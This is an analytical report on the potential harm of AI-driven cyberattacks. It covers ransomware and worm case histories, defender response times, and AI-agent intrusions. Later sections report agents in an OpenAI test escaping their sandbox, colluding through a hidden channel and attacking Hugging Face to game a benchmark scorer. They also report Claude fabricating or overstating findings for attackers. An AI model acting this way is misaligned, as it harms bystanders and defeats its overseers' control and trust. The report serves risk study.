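Scattered Spider, a similar group that Mandiant tracks as UNC3944, did more damage because its members worked with ransomware gangs. In 2023, they reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its help desk and posing as an employee. MGM estimated that the attack reduced its earnings by about $100 million. Investigators have also linked the group to the April 2025 attack on Marks & Spencer, which disrupted the retailer's online sales, stock tracking and refrigerator monitoring. Verizon cites an estimated loss of £300 million (about $400 million). In July 2025, British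 police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over this and related attacks.

These cases show that a loud attacker with modest technical skill can cause a very large loss. They are weaker evidence about what an incoherent attacker can do, because posing as an employee on the phone requires keeping the story straight, answering unexpected questions and knowing what to ask for. Scattered Spider's members were unsophisticated programmers, but they rarely lost track of what they were doing, and once inside they found the systems their victims most needed.

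### A carmaker that could not make cars

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its computer systems at the start of September 2025 after discovering an intrusion, and began restarting production about five weeks later. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades the severity of cyberattacks, put the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion). More than half of this fell on JLR and the rest on its suppliers, dealers and other local businesses, over 5,000 organisations in all. JLR did not confirm at the time that the intruders had used ransomware, but the loss arose, as ransomware losses usually do, because a company could not work.

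The intruders did not need to stay in the network for those five weeks. Once a company has shut down its systems, its losses grow until it restores them, even if it has already locked the attacker out. Fast containment therefore limits the harm only if it happens before the attacker reaches the systems the company depends on.

Ransomware gangs try to prolong this period. Kutscher reports that they increasingly delete backups and attack the software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine, to disable all those servers at once. This takes some planning. If a gang encrypts a company's files but misses its backups, the company can recover without paying.

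In 48% of the ransomware insurance claims that Verizon examined, the victim neither paid a ransom nor had any data-restoration costs. Verizon suggests that some of these attackers failed to encrypt anything, encrypted something unimportant or only threatened to publish stolen data. An agent that broke into networks but chose poorly what to attack inside them would probably produce many more cases like these.

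The size of the victims also matters more than their number. Among businesses with revenue below $25 million, the median claim was $38,000 and the top 2.5% of claims exceeded about $1 million. A lognormal curve through those figures gives an average claim of roughly $150,000, so an attacker would have to breach more than 16,000 such businesses to match the loss from JLR. The comparison is rough because the claims exclude the harm to suppliers, but small businesses usually have far fewer suppliers.

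Many small breaches can still cause a large loss if the victims share a supplier. Attacks and faults in widely used software accounted for only 2% of Verizon's claims, but the top 2.5% of these exceeded $100 million each. Cyentia's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* puts the median cost of extreme incidents involving several organisations at $90 million. An agent working through small companies at random might occasionally enter one that supplies thousands of others. A large loss would then depend on whether the agent, or whoever bought the access, recognised the opportunity.

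### Spies who turned down most of their victims

Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered the network of SolarWinds, an American software company, by September 2019. It hid a back door in updates to Orion, a program for managing company networks, and about 18,000 customers downloaded those updates from March 2020. The back door lay dormant for up to two weeks on each machine, then disguised its messages as Orion's normal traffic.

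The spies could have tried to exploit all 18,000 customers. According to the White House, they went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, well under 1% of the total. Each additional victim would have increased the chance that somebody exposed the whole operation. A single alert about a second phone registered to an employee's account eventually exposed it. The security company FireEye noticed the registration in late 2020, and its investigation led to the back door.

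BitSight and Kovrr, two companies that analyse cyber risk, estimated the insured losses from SolarWinds at $90 million, less than 4% of the cost of the JLR attack. SolarWinds may have mattered just as much, because there is no good way to put a price on stolen government emails. The same is true of the records of who called whom that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, stole from telephone companies. The FBI said in August 2025 that the group had hit at least 200 American companies. A forecast that measures harm only in dollars will largely miss this kind of harm.

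An unreliable agent would have found the SolarWinds operation very difficult because it required keeping a secret for more than a year, leaving most of the networks open to the intruder unexploited and making almost no conspicuous mistakes. Verizon attributes a share of basic web attacks to spies, so espionage doesn't always demand this much. An agent that breaks into 30 poorly defended organisations and copies whatever it finds may collect something useful, but it is unlikely to keep its access for long.

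### Worms and botnets

A worm spreads without anyone directing it, and a botnet is a network of hijacked devices that one attacker controls. Both are extreme tests of what a large number of attacks can do without judgement, because the program follows the same instructions everywhere and cannot correct its author's mistakes.

| Program | Machines infected | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 | $100,000 to $10 million |
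| Mirai, 2016 | Up to 600,000 at once | No reliable total |
| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 | About $4 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No reliable total, but about 49,000 at one company | About $10 billion |

The loss estimates are rough. They come from the US General Accounting Office for the Morris worm, the risk-modelling company Cyence for WannaCry and the White House for NotPetya.

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm when the internet had only about 60,000 computers. The worm checked each computer for an existing copy, to avoid overloading it. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking a positive result, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He greatly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same computer. A computer visited 70 times ended up with about ten extra copies, and machines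 across the country slowed drastically. The worm destroyed no files, so nearly all the harm came from this error, which also made the worm obvious.

Mirai infected cameras, routers and other household devices by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), by Antonakakis and colleagues, found that Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. Restarting a device removed the infection, but Mirai soon reinfected it unless the owner had changed the password. Here retries did make up for a very crude method, because they took little effort and almost nobody was watching the devices.

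Mirai's creators, three young Americans, used the botnet to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. One of them then published the code, apparently to make it harder for police to identify them, and other criminals built their own versions. In October 2016, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites difficult to reach for much of a day. The attackers did not have to enter any of those companies' networks.

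The WannaCry worm encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Before doing any damage, it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got a reply. On the day of the outbreak, a British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address to study the worm and accidentally halted it. The timing mattered because infections grow exponentially early in an outbreak. If they double every hour, stopping a worm three hours sooner prevents seven eighths of them.

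WannaCry still forced English hospitals to cancel about 19,000 appointments and cost the National Health Service an estimated £92 million. Its operators, whom the US government identified as North Korean, collected only about $140,000 in the following months. They had given most victims the same few payment addresses, which made it hard to tell who had paid. The extortion failed because of this flaw, but the damage was no smaller. Cyence's estimate of the victims' losses is nearly 30,000 times what the operators collected.

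NotPetya looked like ransomware but had no working way to restore the files. The US and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack. The attackers hid the program in updates to tax software that Ukrainian businesses used. NotPetya exploited the same flaw as WannaCry and also collected passwords from each machine it infected, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to thousands of patched ones. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The program could not distinguish Ukrainian targets from companies that only did business in Ukraine, so it did enormous damage elsewhere, including in Russia.

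### Which harms have needed coherence

Overloading websites and destroying computers indiscriminately have required the least coherence during the attack, though people had to make good decisions beforehand. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost, and the attackers behind NotPetya had to break into a software company to release their program. Once the two programs were running, they caused billions of dollars of damage without a plan for any particular victim.

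Extortion is an intermediate case. An attacker can disrupt a company with a few crude actions, but the most costly attacks involved finding the victim's most important systems. Collecting a ransom takes further organisation, as WannaCry's operators found. Victims can suffer large losses without paying anything, so an agent that is bad at extortion could still do a lot of harm.

Long espionage operations and very large targeted thefts, like the one from Bybit, have depended most on coherence, and extra attempts do little to make up for a lack of it.

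An AI agent has much more technical knowledge than the amateurs but less dependable judgement. Lapsus$ could often get past defences by deceiving people when it could not have broken them technically. The best agents can break into a hardened test network without deceiving anyone, but might then waste the access or overlook the system that matters. A person supervising several agents could supply some of the missing judgement, and together they could be more dangerous than either alone.

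Agents can work far more hours than a skilled team, but running more copies does not give them the restraint that kept the SolarWinds operation hidden.

A worm cannot change its approach, but an agent facing WannaCry's problem could in principle have removed the check for the web address and kept spreading. An agent can also choose its victims, so it could either avoid unintended damage like NotPetya's or look for companies whose failure would harm thousands of others.

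Worms can spread much faster than AI attackers because each machine they infect attacks others at no cost to the author. If every infected machine infected one more each hour, a single infection would become more than 16 million within a day, provided enough vulnerable machines existed. By contrast, an operator running 100 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra, at the median of 15.4 hours per successful run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range, would complete about 156 intrusions a day and spend about $26,000 on computing. The operator would have to double the spending to double the number of intrusions.

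Those 156 intrusions could still affect many machines, since one company network may contain tens of thousands. But the operator depends on computing power that the model's developer or a cloud provider may be able to cut off. An agent that ran an open-weight model on its victims' own machines would not need that outside computing power and could spread more like a worm. The most capable models need far more powerful hardware than an ordinary office computer has, so the agent would have to either use a weaker model or look for victims with suitable servers.

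## How fast defenders detect and contain intruders

An AI agent spreads more slowly than WannaCry or NotPetya did, so defenders have some time to notice it and shut it out before it finishes. Whether they have enough time depends on how quickly attackers and defenders work. Security companies publish times for both, but the best-known figures cover only some cases.

### How quickly intruders move

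According to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026), the average breakout time for criminals fell from 1 hour 58 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2018 report to 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. The median was probably shorter.

However, the average breakout time leaves out every intruder who never reached a second machine. Suppose three intruders would need 10 minutes, one hour and ten hours to break out, and the defender removes anyone still on the first machine after two hours. The recorded average is 35 minutes, but it would have been 3 hours 43 minutes if all three had been left alone. Better defence can therefore make attackers look faster. The average also leaves out any agent that gets lost on the first machine.

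Some intruders steal data without moving to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that deceived employees over the telephone to take over their accounts, then stole data from online services in under five minutes. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure, though its executives have not agreed on a replacement.

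Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined more than 750 incidents and reported a time of 72 minutes from first access to data theft for the fastest 25% of intrusions. That percentage appears in the press release, reproduced in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), while the *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) refers only to "the fastest cases". BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* (2026) presented 72 minutes, down from 285 a year before, as the time attackers now need in general. Yet most intrusions took longer: three in four if 72 minutes is the slowest time in the fastest quarter, or seven in eight if it is the median of that quarter.

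These figures also mostly describe attacks run by people. The security company Rapid7 found in October 2026 that human operators still drove most of the attacks it tracked. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had called the record 27-second breakout "machine speed", but said in September that it was human speed with better tools.

Agents may be much faster than human intruders. Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of intelligence, told Columbus that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person, though some of the agents' commands are probably retries. Coker (2026) reports Microsoft's view that AI has cut data theft and lateral movement from days to minutes, but this describes a trend rather than a typical time.

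### From a new flaw to an attack

Defenders also have to patch each new software flaw before someone uses it against them. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, puts the median time from a flaw's discovery in the wild to a working attack at under 24 hours. The time from public disclosure to use in attacks has shrunk to less than ten days.

Other companies measure from different events. CrowdStrike counts from the release of a proof of concept, code that shows how to exploit a flaw. Kutscher reports an average of minus seven days, which means attackers began using a flaw, on average, a week before its patch came out.

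| Attacker's clock | Time | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| First foothold to second machine | 29 minutes | Average of criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike recorded in 2025 |
| First access to data theft | 72 minutes | Fastest 25% of Palo Alto Networks' cases, October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Discovery in the wild to working attack | Under 24 hours | Median in Microsoft's report |
| Public proof of concept to attack | Within 48 hours | 88% of the exploitation of such flaws that CrowdStrike observed, January to June 2026 |
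| Disclosure to attack | Three days | Average for high-severity flaws that attackers exploited, from Rapid7 |
| Patch to attack | −7 days | Average in Kutscher's 2025 data |

The last three rows leave out the great majority of flaws, those that nobody exploited. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that real attacks concentrate on a small subset. Microsoft expected about 72,000 new flaws in 2026, equivalent to about 42,000 over seven months. From November 2025 to May 2026, also seven months, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added just over 110 flaws to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. That is about 0.3% of the expected number of new flaws, though some exploitation goes unnoticed and the catalogue also includes older flaws.

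A company therefore has to patch only the dangerous flaws within a day, but ordinary schedules are too slow for that. A company that installs updates once a month waits 15 days on average for the next round, and 93% of the time it is still exposed 48 hours after a flaw becomes public. With weekly updates, the figure is 71%. Some organisations take months, as the WannaCry outbreak showed.

Microsoft's testers add that every patch reveals where the flaw was, and that AI makes it easier for attackers to work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Microsoft expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply for several years before it declines. Even instant patching would not stop the attacks that make Kutscher's average negative, because they began before a patch existed. A company has to catch those intruders after they break in.

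### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days combines very different cases. The median was 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them about it. For espionage, it was 122 days.

| Who first noticed | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker, by announcing it | 14% | 44% |

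These shares come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Attackers who announce themselves shorten the recorded dwell time even when detection hasn't improved. Suppose spies go unnoticed for 60 days and ransomware gangs reveal themselves after five. The median dwell time is 60 days if 40 of 100 intrusions involve ransomware, but five days if 60 do. This effect probably explains part of the long decline from a median of 146 days in 2015, a figure often compared with Kutscher's data.

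The effect may now be weakening. Palo Alto Networks found that encryption-based extortion fell by 15% in a year, as more attackers skipped encryption and went straight to stealing data. The company describes this approach as faster and quieter, and it lets a gang choose when to reveal itself.

A median also does not show how long the slowest cases last. Mandiant found that victims discovered slightly fewer intrusions within a week in 2025, and that more intrusions lasted between a week and six months. If an agent installed a back door in an organisation that was slow to detect intruders, it could make many mistakes over several months before anyone looked.

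Mandiant's sample is unusual too, since it consists of organisations that needed outside investigators. It leaves out intrusions that a company's own staff stopped within minutes, which makes defenders look slower than they are, and intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, which makes them look faster. CrowdStrike mainly sees companies that pay for its monitoring, which are probably better protected than most. In 2026 it also began to count automated attacks alongside those carried out by hand, which makes its trend figures harder to interpret.

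### From alert to containment

SecureWorld's *Decoding the Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* summarises a Microsoft finding that the speed of the response matters more than anything else once someone has noticed an intruder. There is much less data on this stage. IBM's average of 64 days to contain a breach is too coarse to help with an attack that lasts hours.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, published a more useful record after an attack on September 21, 2026. Columbus reports that the attackers got in through two previously unknown flaws and that AI agents ran the rest of the intrusion. The institute detected it in 19 minutes. It then took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine to contain the attack.

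Detection accounted for about 1% of the total, so an instant alert would have made almost no difference. The institute's volunteers had to assemble in person, and a company with a permanent security team should be faster. But 28 hours is nearly three times the ten-hour containment time in the earlier examples of attackers racing defenders.

CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intruder in one minute, investigating in ten and removing them in 60. Meyers now calls that rule "kind of dead". A company that met it would take 71 minutes to remove an intruder, more than twice the average breakout time.

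Nights and weekends can add many hours to response times. A team that works from nine to five on weekdays is present for 40 of the week's 168 hours. If an alert arrives at a random time, the wait until someone is at work averages 15 hours and has a 73% chance of exceeding one hour. An attacker who starts at 5 p.m. on a Friday has 64 hours before the team returns. That is enough time for an agent to make four attempts in a row if each takes 15.4 hours, the time GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range.

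Larger companies often avoid this gap by employing night staff or paying an outside firm to watch their networks. Software could also respond overnight, but people still have to resolve about two-thirds of threats by hand, according to *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026).

### How many organisations would stop an intruder in time

No dataset records detection and containment times for a representative sample of organisations, so any estimate has to combine several sources. Cisco's *Relentless Defense* (2026), a survey of 8,000 security practitioners, provides a rough way to divide organisations by speed. Cisco put 8% of defenders in its best group, 39% in the next and 53% in the two weakest. It did not measure the groups' containment times, so the times below are assumptions.

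| Group | Share | Median time to notice a quiet intruder | Median time to contain after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, meeting CrowdStrike's old target | 8% | 1 minute | 70 minutes |
| Middle, like the Dutch institute | 39% | 19 minutes | 28 hours |
| Slow, like Mandiant's cases | 53% | 14 days | 28 hours |

Real times vary around these medians, so the calculation assumes they follow lognormal distributions, like those for losses in the last section. With σ = 1 for containment, about two-thirds of containment times in the slower groups fall between 10 and 76 hours. Detection times with the 14-day median vary more (σ = 2), and about two-thirds fall between two and 103 days. For simplicity, the calculation treats the one-minute and 19-minute detection times as fixed.

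An organisation stops an intrusion if it detects and contains the intruder in less time than the intruder needs after getting in. An intruder counts as loud if even the slow group notices it within 19 minutes.

| Intruder and response | Needs 1 hour | Needs 10 hours | Needs 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, current response times | 3% | 14% | 47% |
| Loud, current response times | 3% | 21% | 84% |
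| Quiet, everyone contains in about 70 minutes | 15% | 48% | 58% |
| Loud, everyone contains in about 70 minutes | 31% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

Being loud costs a three-day intruder a great deal and a one-hour intruder almost nothing. On these assumptions, about a third of organisations would stop a loud agent that needed 15.4 hours. About one in nine would stop one that needed 5 hours 18 minutes, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time on the range. (A real network could take longer.)

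The result for one-hour intrusions depends little on the 28-hour figure, which comes from a single group of volunteers. If the slower organisations took ten hours instead, 53% of all organisations would stop a loud ten-hour intruder, but still only 4% would stop a loud one-hour intruder. The size of the fast group matters more, because doubling it to 16% would roughly double the share that stops a one-hour intruder.

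The estimate for quiet intruders is probably too optimistic about the middle group, which would not always notice a careful spy within 19 minutes. It may be too pessimistic about the slow group, because Mandiant's cases exclude intrusions that victims quickly handled on their own.

### Whether automation shortens the response

The last two rows of the table require containment within about an hour everywhere, which few organisations could manage with people alone. Vendors say that software can do it. Microsoft's *The state of cyber defense* claims that defenders already use AI to cut response times from hours to minutes. Mitiga's *Under 3 Minutes* advertises an average response time of less than three minutes, including the time to decide whether an alert is real. Neither claim comes with a comparison of similar organisations with and without the software, so neither shows how much time automation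 saves.

The measured results come mainly from laboratories and are mixed. Roh and colleagues' decoy system typically diverted one AI attacker in under half a minute, which is a form of containment. But in the trials by Balassone and colleagues, early detection did not predict the outcome; a quick alert helps only if the defender then takes the right action.

AI also helps sort alerts on real networks. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting team uses it to help narrow 14 million possible signs of intrusion a day to about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or one notification for roughly every 140,000 signs. People couldn't read that many signs, so the work depends on automation, but the figures don't measure how many real intrusions the software discards or how quickly customers act on the notifications.

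Companies are more cautious about letting software cut off an intruder, because a wrong decision can stop their own work. In the earlier example, software that disconnected a machine for every false alert would take 100 healthy machines offline each day. Even a justified shutdown can be very expensive, as Jaguar Land Rover found. Still, 91% of security practitioners planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027, according to a survey cited in Cybersecurity Dive's sponsored article *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026).

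Less drastic actions are easier to automate. Locking one account for an hour is a minor inconvenience if the alert is false, and it could ruin a one-hour intrusion. But even an agent that only tried hundreds of wrong passwords could cause disruption by triggering such locks across a company.

Some delays are mainly organisational. When Cisco asked practitioners what would have helped most in their last incident, six in ten pointed to fixing an organisational problem such as disconnected teams, scattered data or missing skills. Palo Alto Networks likewise found that the evidence of an intrusion was often in the victim's records, but staff had to piece it together from separate systems during the attack. AI could plausibly speed up that search for evidence, but organisations would still have to decide who has the authority to shut down a factory.

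More attacks could also lengthen containment times by overloading the people who respond. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports a warning from Palo Alto Networks' researchers that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload. Suppose a response team can handle an average of ten incidents a week and receives an average of five, arriving at random times. In the simplest queueing model, an incident takes an average of 1.4 days from arrival to resolution. If the team receives nine a week instead, the average rises to seven days. An 80% increase in incidents makes resolution take five times as long, so many clumsy intrusions could give a more capable attacker extra time in another victim's network.

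## Real intrusions run by AI agents

The response times in the last section come mostly from attacks run by people. Since late 2025, several companies have described intrusions in which AI agents carried out most of the steps on real networks, where no test designer had planted a route for them to find. These accounts are few, and most come from companies that sell AI models or security services.

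### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it attributes to the Chinese state was using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into networks. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified some of the affected organisations.

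Human operators chose the targets and then let Claude work. Several copies of Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort. The human share was lower in its two worked examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing it. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator's share of the time was about 4% in the first example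 and 5% in the second. At the first example's ratio, one operator could oversee about 25 such jobs at once.

That would work only if the operator could trust the agents' reports. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and critical discoveries that turned out to be public information. Someone had to check these claims, so an operator with 25 agents would probably have spent much longer than six minutes on each.

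There are good reasons to doubt the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests, and published no technical traces that would let other researchers find the intrusions and make their own count. Anthropic also sees only what happens in its own products, so any work the operators did by hand or with other tools is missing from the total, which would make the AI's share look larger than it was.

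A share of operations is also an odd measure of autonomy. If an agent makes 1,000 routine requests and a person makes three decisions, the agent has done 99.7% of the operations, even if the intrusion would have stopped had the person not made any one of those decisions. Some of the campaign's coherence came from ordinary programming, because the operators had built software around Claude that tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

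These doubts are about how much the agents could have done without their operators, which the evidence doesn't settle. They don't show that people secretly ran the attack step by step. At its busiest, Claude carried out several operations per second, faster than anyone could have typed them.

### What the low yield shows

Anthropic confirmed a handful of breaches among about 30 targets. If a handful means five, the success rate was 17%, but with so few targets the underlying rate could plausibly be from 6% to 35%.

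It is unclear how many of the failed intrusions were due to the agents' errors, because nobody knows how often a skilled human team would have broken into the same 30 organisations. Many were large and presumably well defended. Anthropic also interrupted the campaign, so some intrusions may have failed only because the attackers lost their accounts, and it counted only the breaches it could verify. The models of the time were also much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that same month, could reliably complete only hacking tasks that take an expert about 15 minutes.

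A low success rate can still be worthwhile for the attacker. If the operators spent 30 minutes on each of 30 targets, five breaches would take 15 hours of human work, or three hours each. Few human teams could get into a major company with so little work.

The operators also appear to have passed their access to other teams for longer operations. If so, the agents only had to get in and leave a foothold that people could use. They never had to stay hidden for months, which is the part of espionage that an unreliable agent is worst at.

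### Under ten hours and under six

Two cases published in September 2026 are mainly about speed. In the first, an attacker broke into a company's network and, in less than ten hours, collected passwords, took over the system that stored the company's most powerful credentials and reached its cloud services. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* estimates that human operators would normally need about two weeks for this much work. A person set the objectives and made the important decisions, while specialised agents did the work and shared their results.

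A person working eight-hour days would put in 80 hours over two working weeks, which makes the agents at least eight times faster. Counting all 336 hours in two weeks would make them at least 34 times faster. Both figures rest on Unit 42's judgement of how long people would have needed, since no human team attacked the same network. The claim that the attacker used leading AI models came partly from the attacker, who had reason to exaggerate during ransom negotiations. Unit 42 did find signs that support it, such as structured notes that passed information between agents.

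The agents tried to plant back doors in the company's code, but a rule against unapproved changes stopped them. They still set up several other ways to return, and used the company's own AI services to continue the attack at its expense. Running agents on stolen computing power weakens one of the defences against large-scale AI attacks, because the attacker spends less and depends less on an account that a model developer can close.

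The attacker also had the agents write an 80-page report on the company's security failings. According to Fidelis Security, Unit 42 later clarified that this was an intrusion, not a ransomware attack, although the attacker did negotiate over a ransom. The distinction matters for estimating harm because the largest ransomware losses occur when companies cannot operate.

Google investigated the other case. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker, probably seeking money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents solved technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. They collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, an average of at least one every 11 seconds.

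ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* explains that the first organisation served mainly as a base, because the stolen credentials belonged to third parties. Credential theft suits an unreliable agent very well, because the steps are short and software can test the results. But the thousands of stolen credentials shouldn't be counted as thousands of breached companies, because many may open minor accounts or belong to the same few organisations, and somebody still has to use or sell them.

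Not every AI-assisted campaign is fast. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, a wiki entry on an investigation by the company Gambit Security, describes one operator who used two AI tools against nine government targets over about seven weeks, or more than five days per target. The campaign is striking because one person ran an operation of a size that, according to the entry, previously required a team.

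### A campaign in which the agent breached nobody

An attacker in Zhuhai, China, used both an AI agent and manual methods, which allows a rough comparison of the two. Unit 42 found that the attacker had tried to exploit more than 460 targets in all. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model and received commands through Telegram.

In a session on May 7, 2026, the agent received a task and then apparently worked alone. It picked a recently disclosed flaw in one program, found 84 systems running that program and identified one that looked vulnerable. The system's configuration blocked the attack. The agent decided that the program was not worth more effort, compared ten families of products and moved on to a more popular one, which ran on 25,209 systems in China. It sampled about 100 of them and found three running vulnerable versions. Attacking them required a web form that accepted files without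 a login. One system had three forms, but all required a login, and the agent found no open form on the more than 50 other systems it scanned.

The agent breached nothing. By hand, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

| | Agent's session | Manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Programs attacked | 2 | 4 |
| Organisations with confirmed data theft | 0 | 3 |
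| Other systems on which the attacker ran commands | 0 | 11 |

The person did better in this comparison, but may have chosen easier flaws. Unit 42 recovered only part of the record, and the attacker had deleted a list of further targets, so nobody can calculate a success rate for either method.

Unit 42 considers the agent to have narrowly failed, since systems with weaker settings would have been open to attack. That is true, but stronger settings are a large part of what stops attacks in practice, and a competent attacker would check for them early. The agent's planning was otherwise reasonable. It recognised a dead end, changed targets and correctly worked out why the next attack would fail.

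The agent also stopped after checking only 100 of the 25,209 systems. If those 100 were typical, finding none open to attack is still consistent with up to about 3% of the full list, or roughly 740 systems, being open. Unit 42 thinks the attacker let the agent narrow its search to save computing power. An agent that checked the whole list might have found victims without being any more skilled.

The agent's worst mistake was to expose the attacker's entire working directory to the internet when asked to share some files. The directory included tools, passwords, target lists and records of the agent's sessions, and investigators learned more from it than from all the agent's scanning. The attacker had been careful elsewhere, deleting files after use and turning off some logging.

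### How a test became an attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which no person planned. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model it had trained to be highly persistent on the ExploitGym benchmark. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full ability. Some of the agents escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get information that might help them pass.

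Impossible tasks appear to have been the main cause. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they discovered that they could leave messages in an internal service that supplied them with software.

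OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files from July 8 to 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

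Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage from its technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of them were more interested in how the automatic scorer worked.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily counts.

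| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up a way to send commands |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Breaking into Hugging Face and spreading |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network, using stolen credentials |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

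At about 04:40 UTC on Saturday, one agent found a way to read private files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent ran its first command there at about 16:00. By 19:53, agents had full control of one of the underlying machines. At 22:43, they used a stolen credential to gain administrator access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that run services together. The credential gave this much access only because someone had misconfigured it.

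According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one worker (a program that processes users' data) to having administrative access on several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 workers in all.

This was fast for such deep access, although the first stage, from the agents' first command to control of a whole machine, took almost four hours. By comparison, the criminals CrowdStrike tracked took 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine. The agents' advantage was that hundreds of them could keep trying different approaches through a Saturday night.

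### Limited damage

The agents took five datasets containing solutions to security tests, four private code repositories and a large number of credentials. noze reports that Hugging Face found no effect on customers' data and used its network records to rule out bulk copying of the internal database the agents had read. In its first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had found no tampering with the public models, datasets and applications it hosts. It still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it has not published what this cost.

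The agents' goals probably limited the damage more than their abilities did. One agent noticed that a stolen key would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but decided that this was outside its task and too great an ethical risk. It still went on using other stolen credentials. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, but judged that this might be manipulative and asked the other agents for permission first. A criminal would have given the agents a different goal and might have removed such hesitation. An extortionist with the same access could have tried to shut the company down.

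The incident is therefore weak evidence about how much money such an attack can cost, but much stronger evidence about how far agents can get.

### Mistaken beliefs and wasted work

The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string of text, and within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the right string for any task. They did not submit these strings because they believed the scorer would also read a record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the string improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and METR concluded that the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the strings.

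Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face because of a false belief, and would otherwise have left the company alone. In most of the laboratory failures, false beliefs instead wasted the attacker's time and spared the victim. Incoherent attackers can harm bystanders for reasons that make little sense, so it is harder for a company to predict whether it is a likely target.

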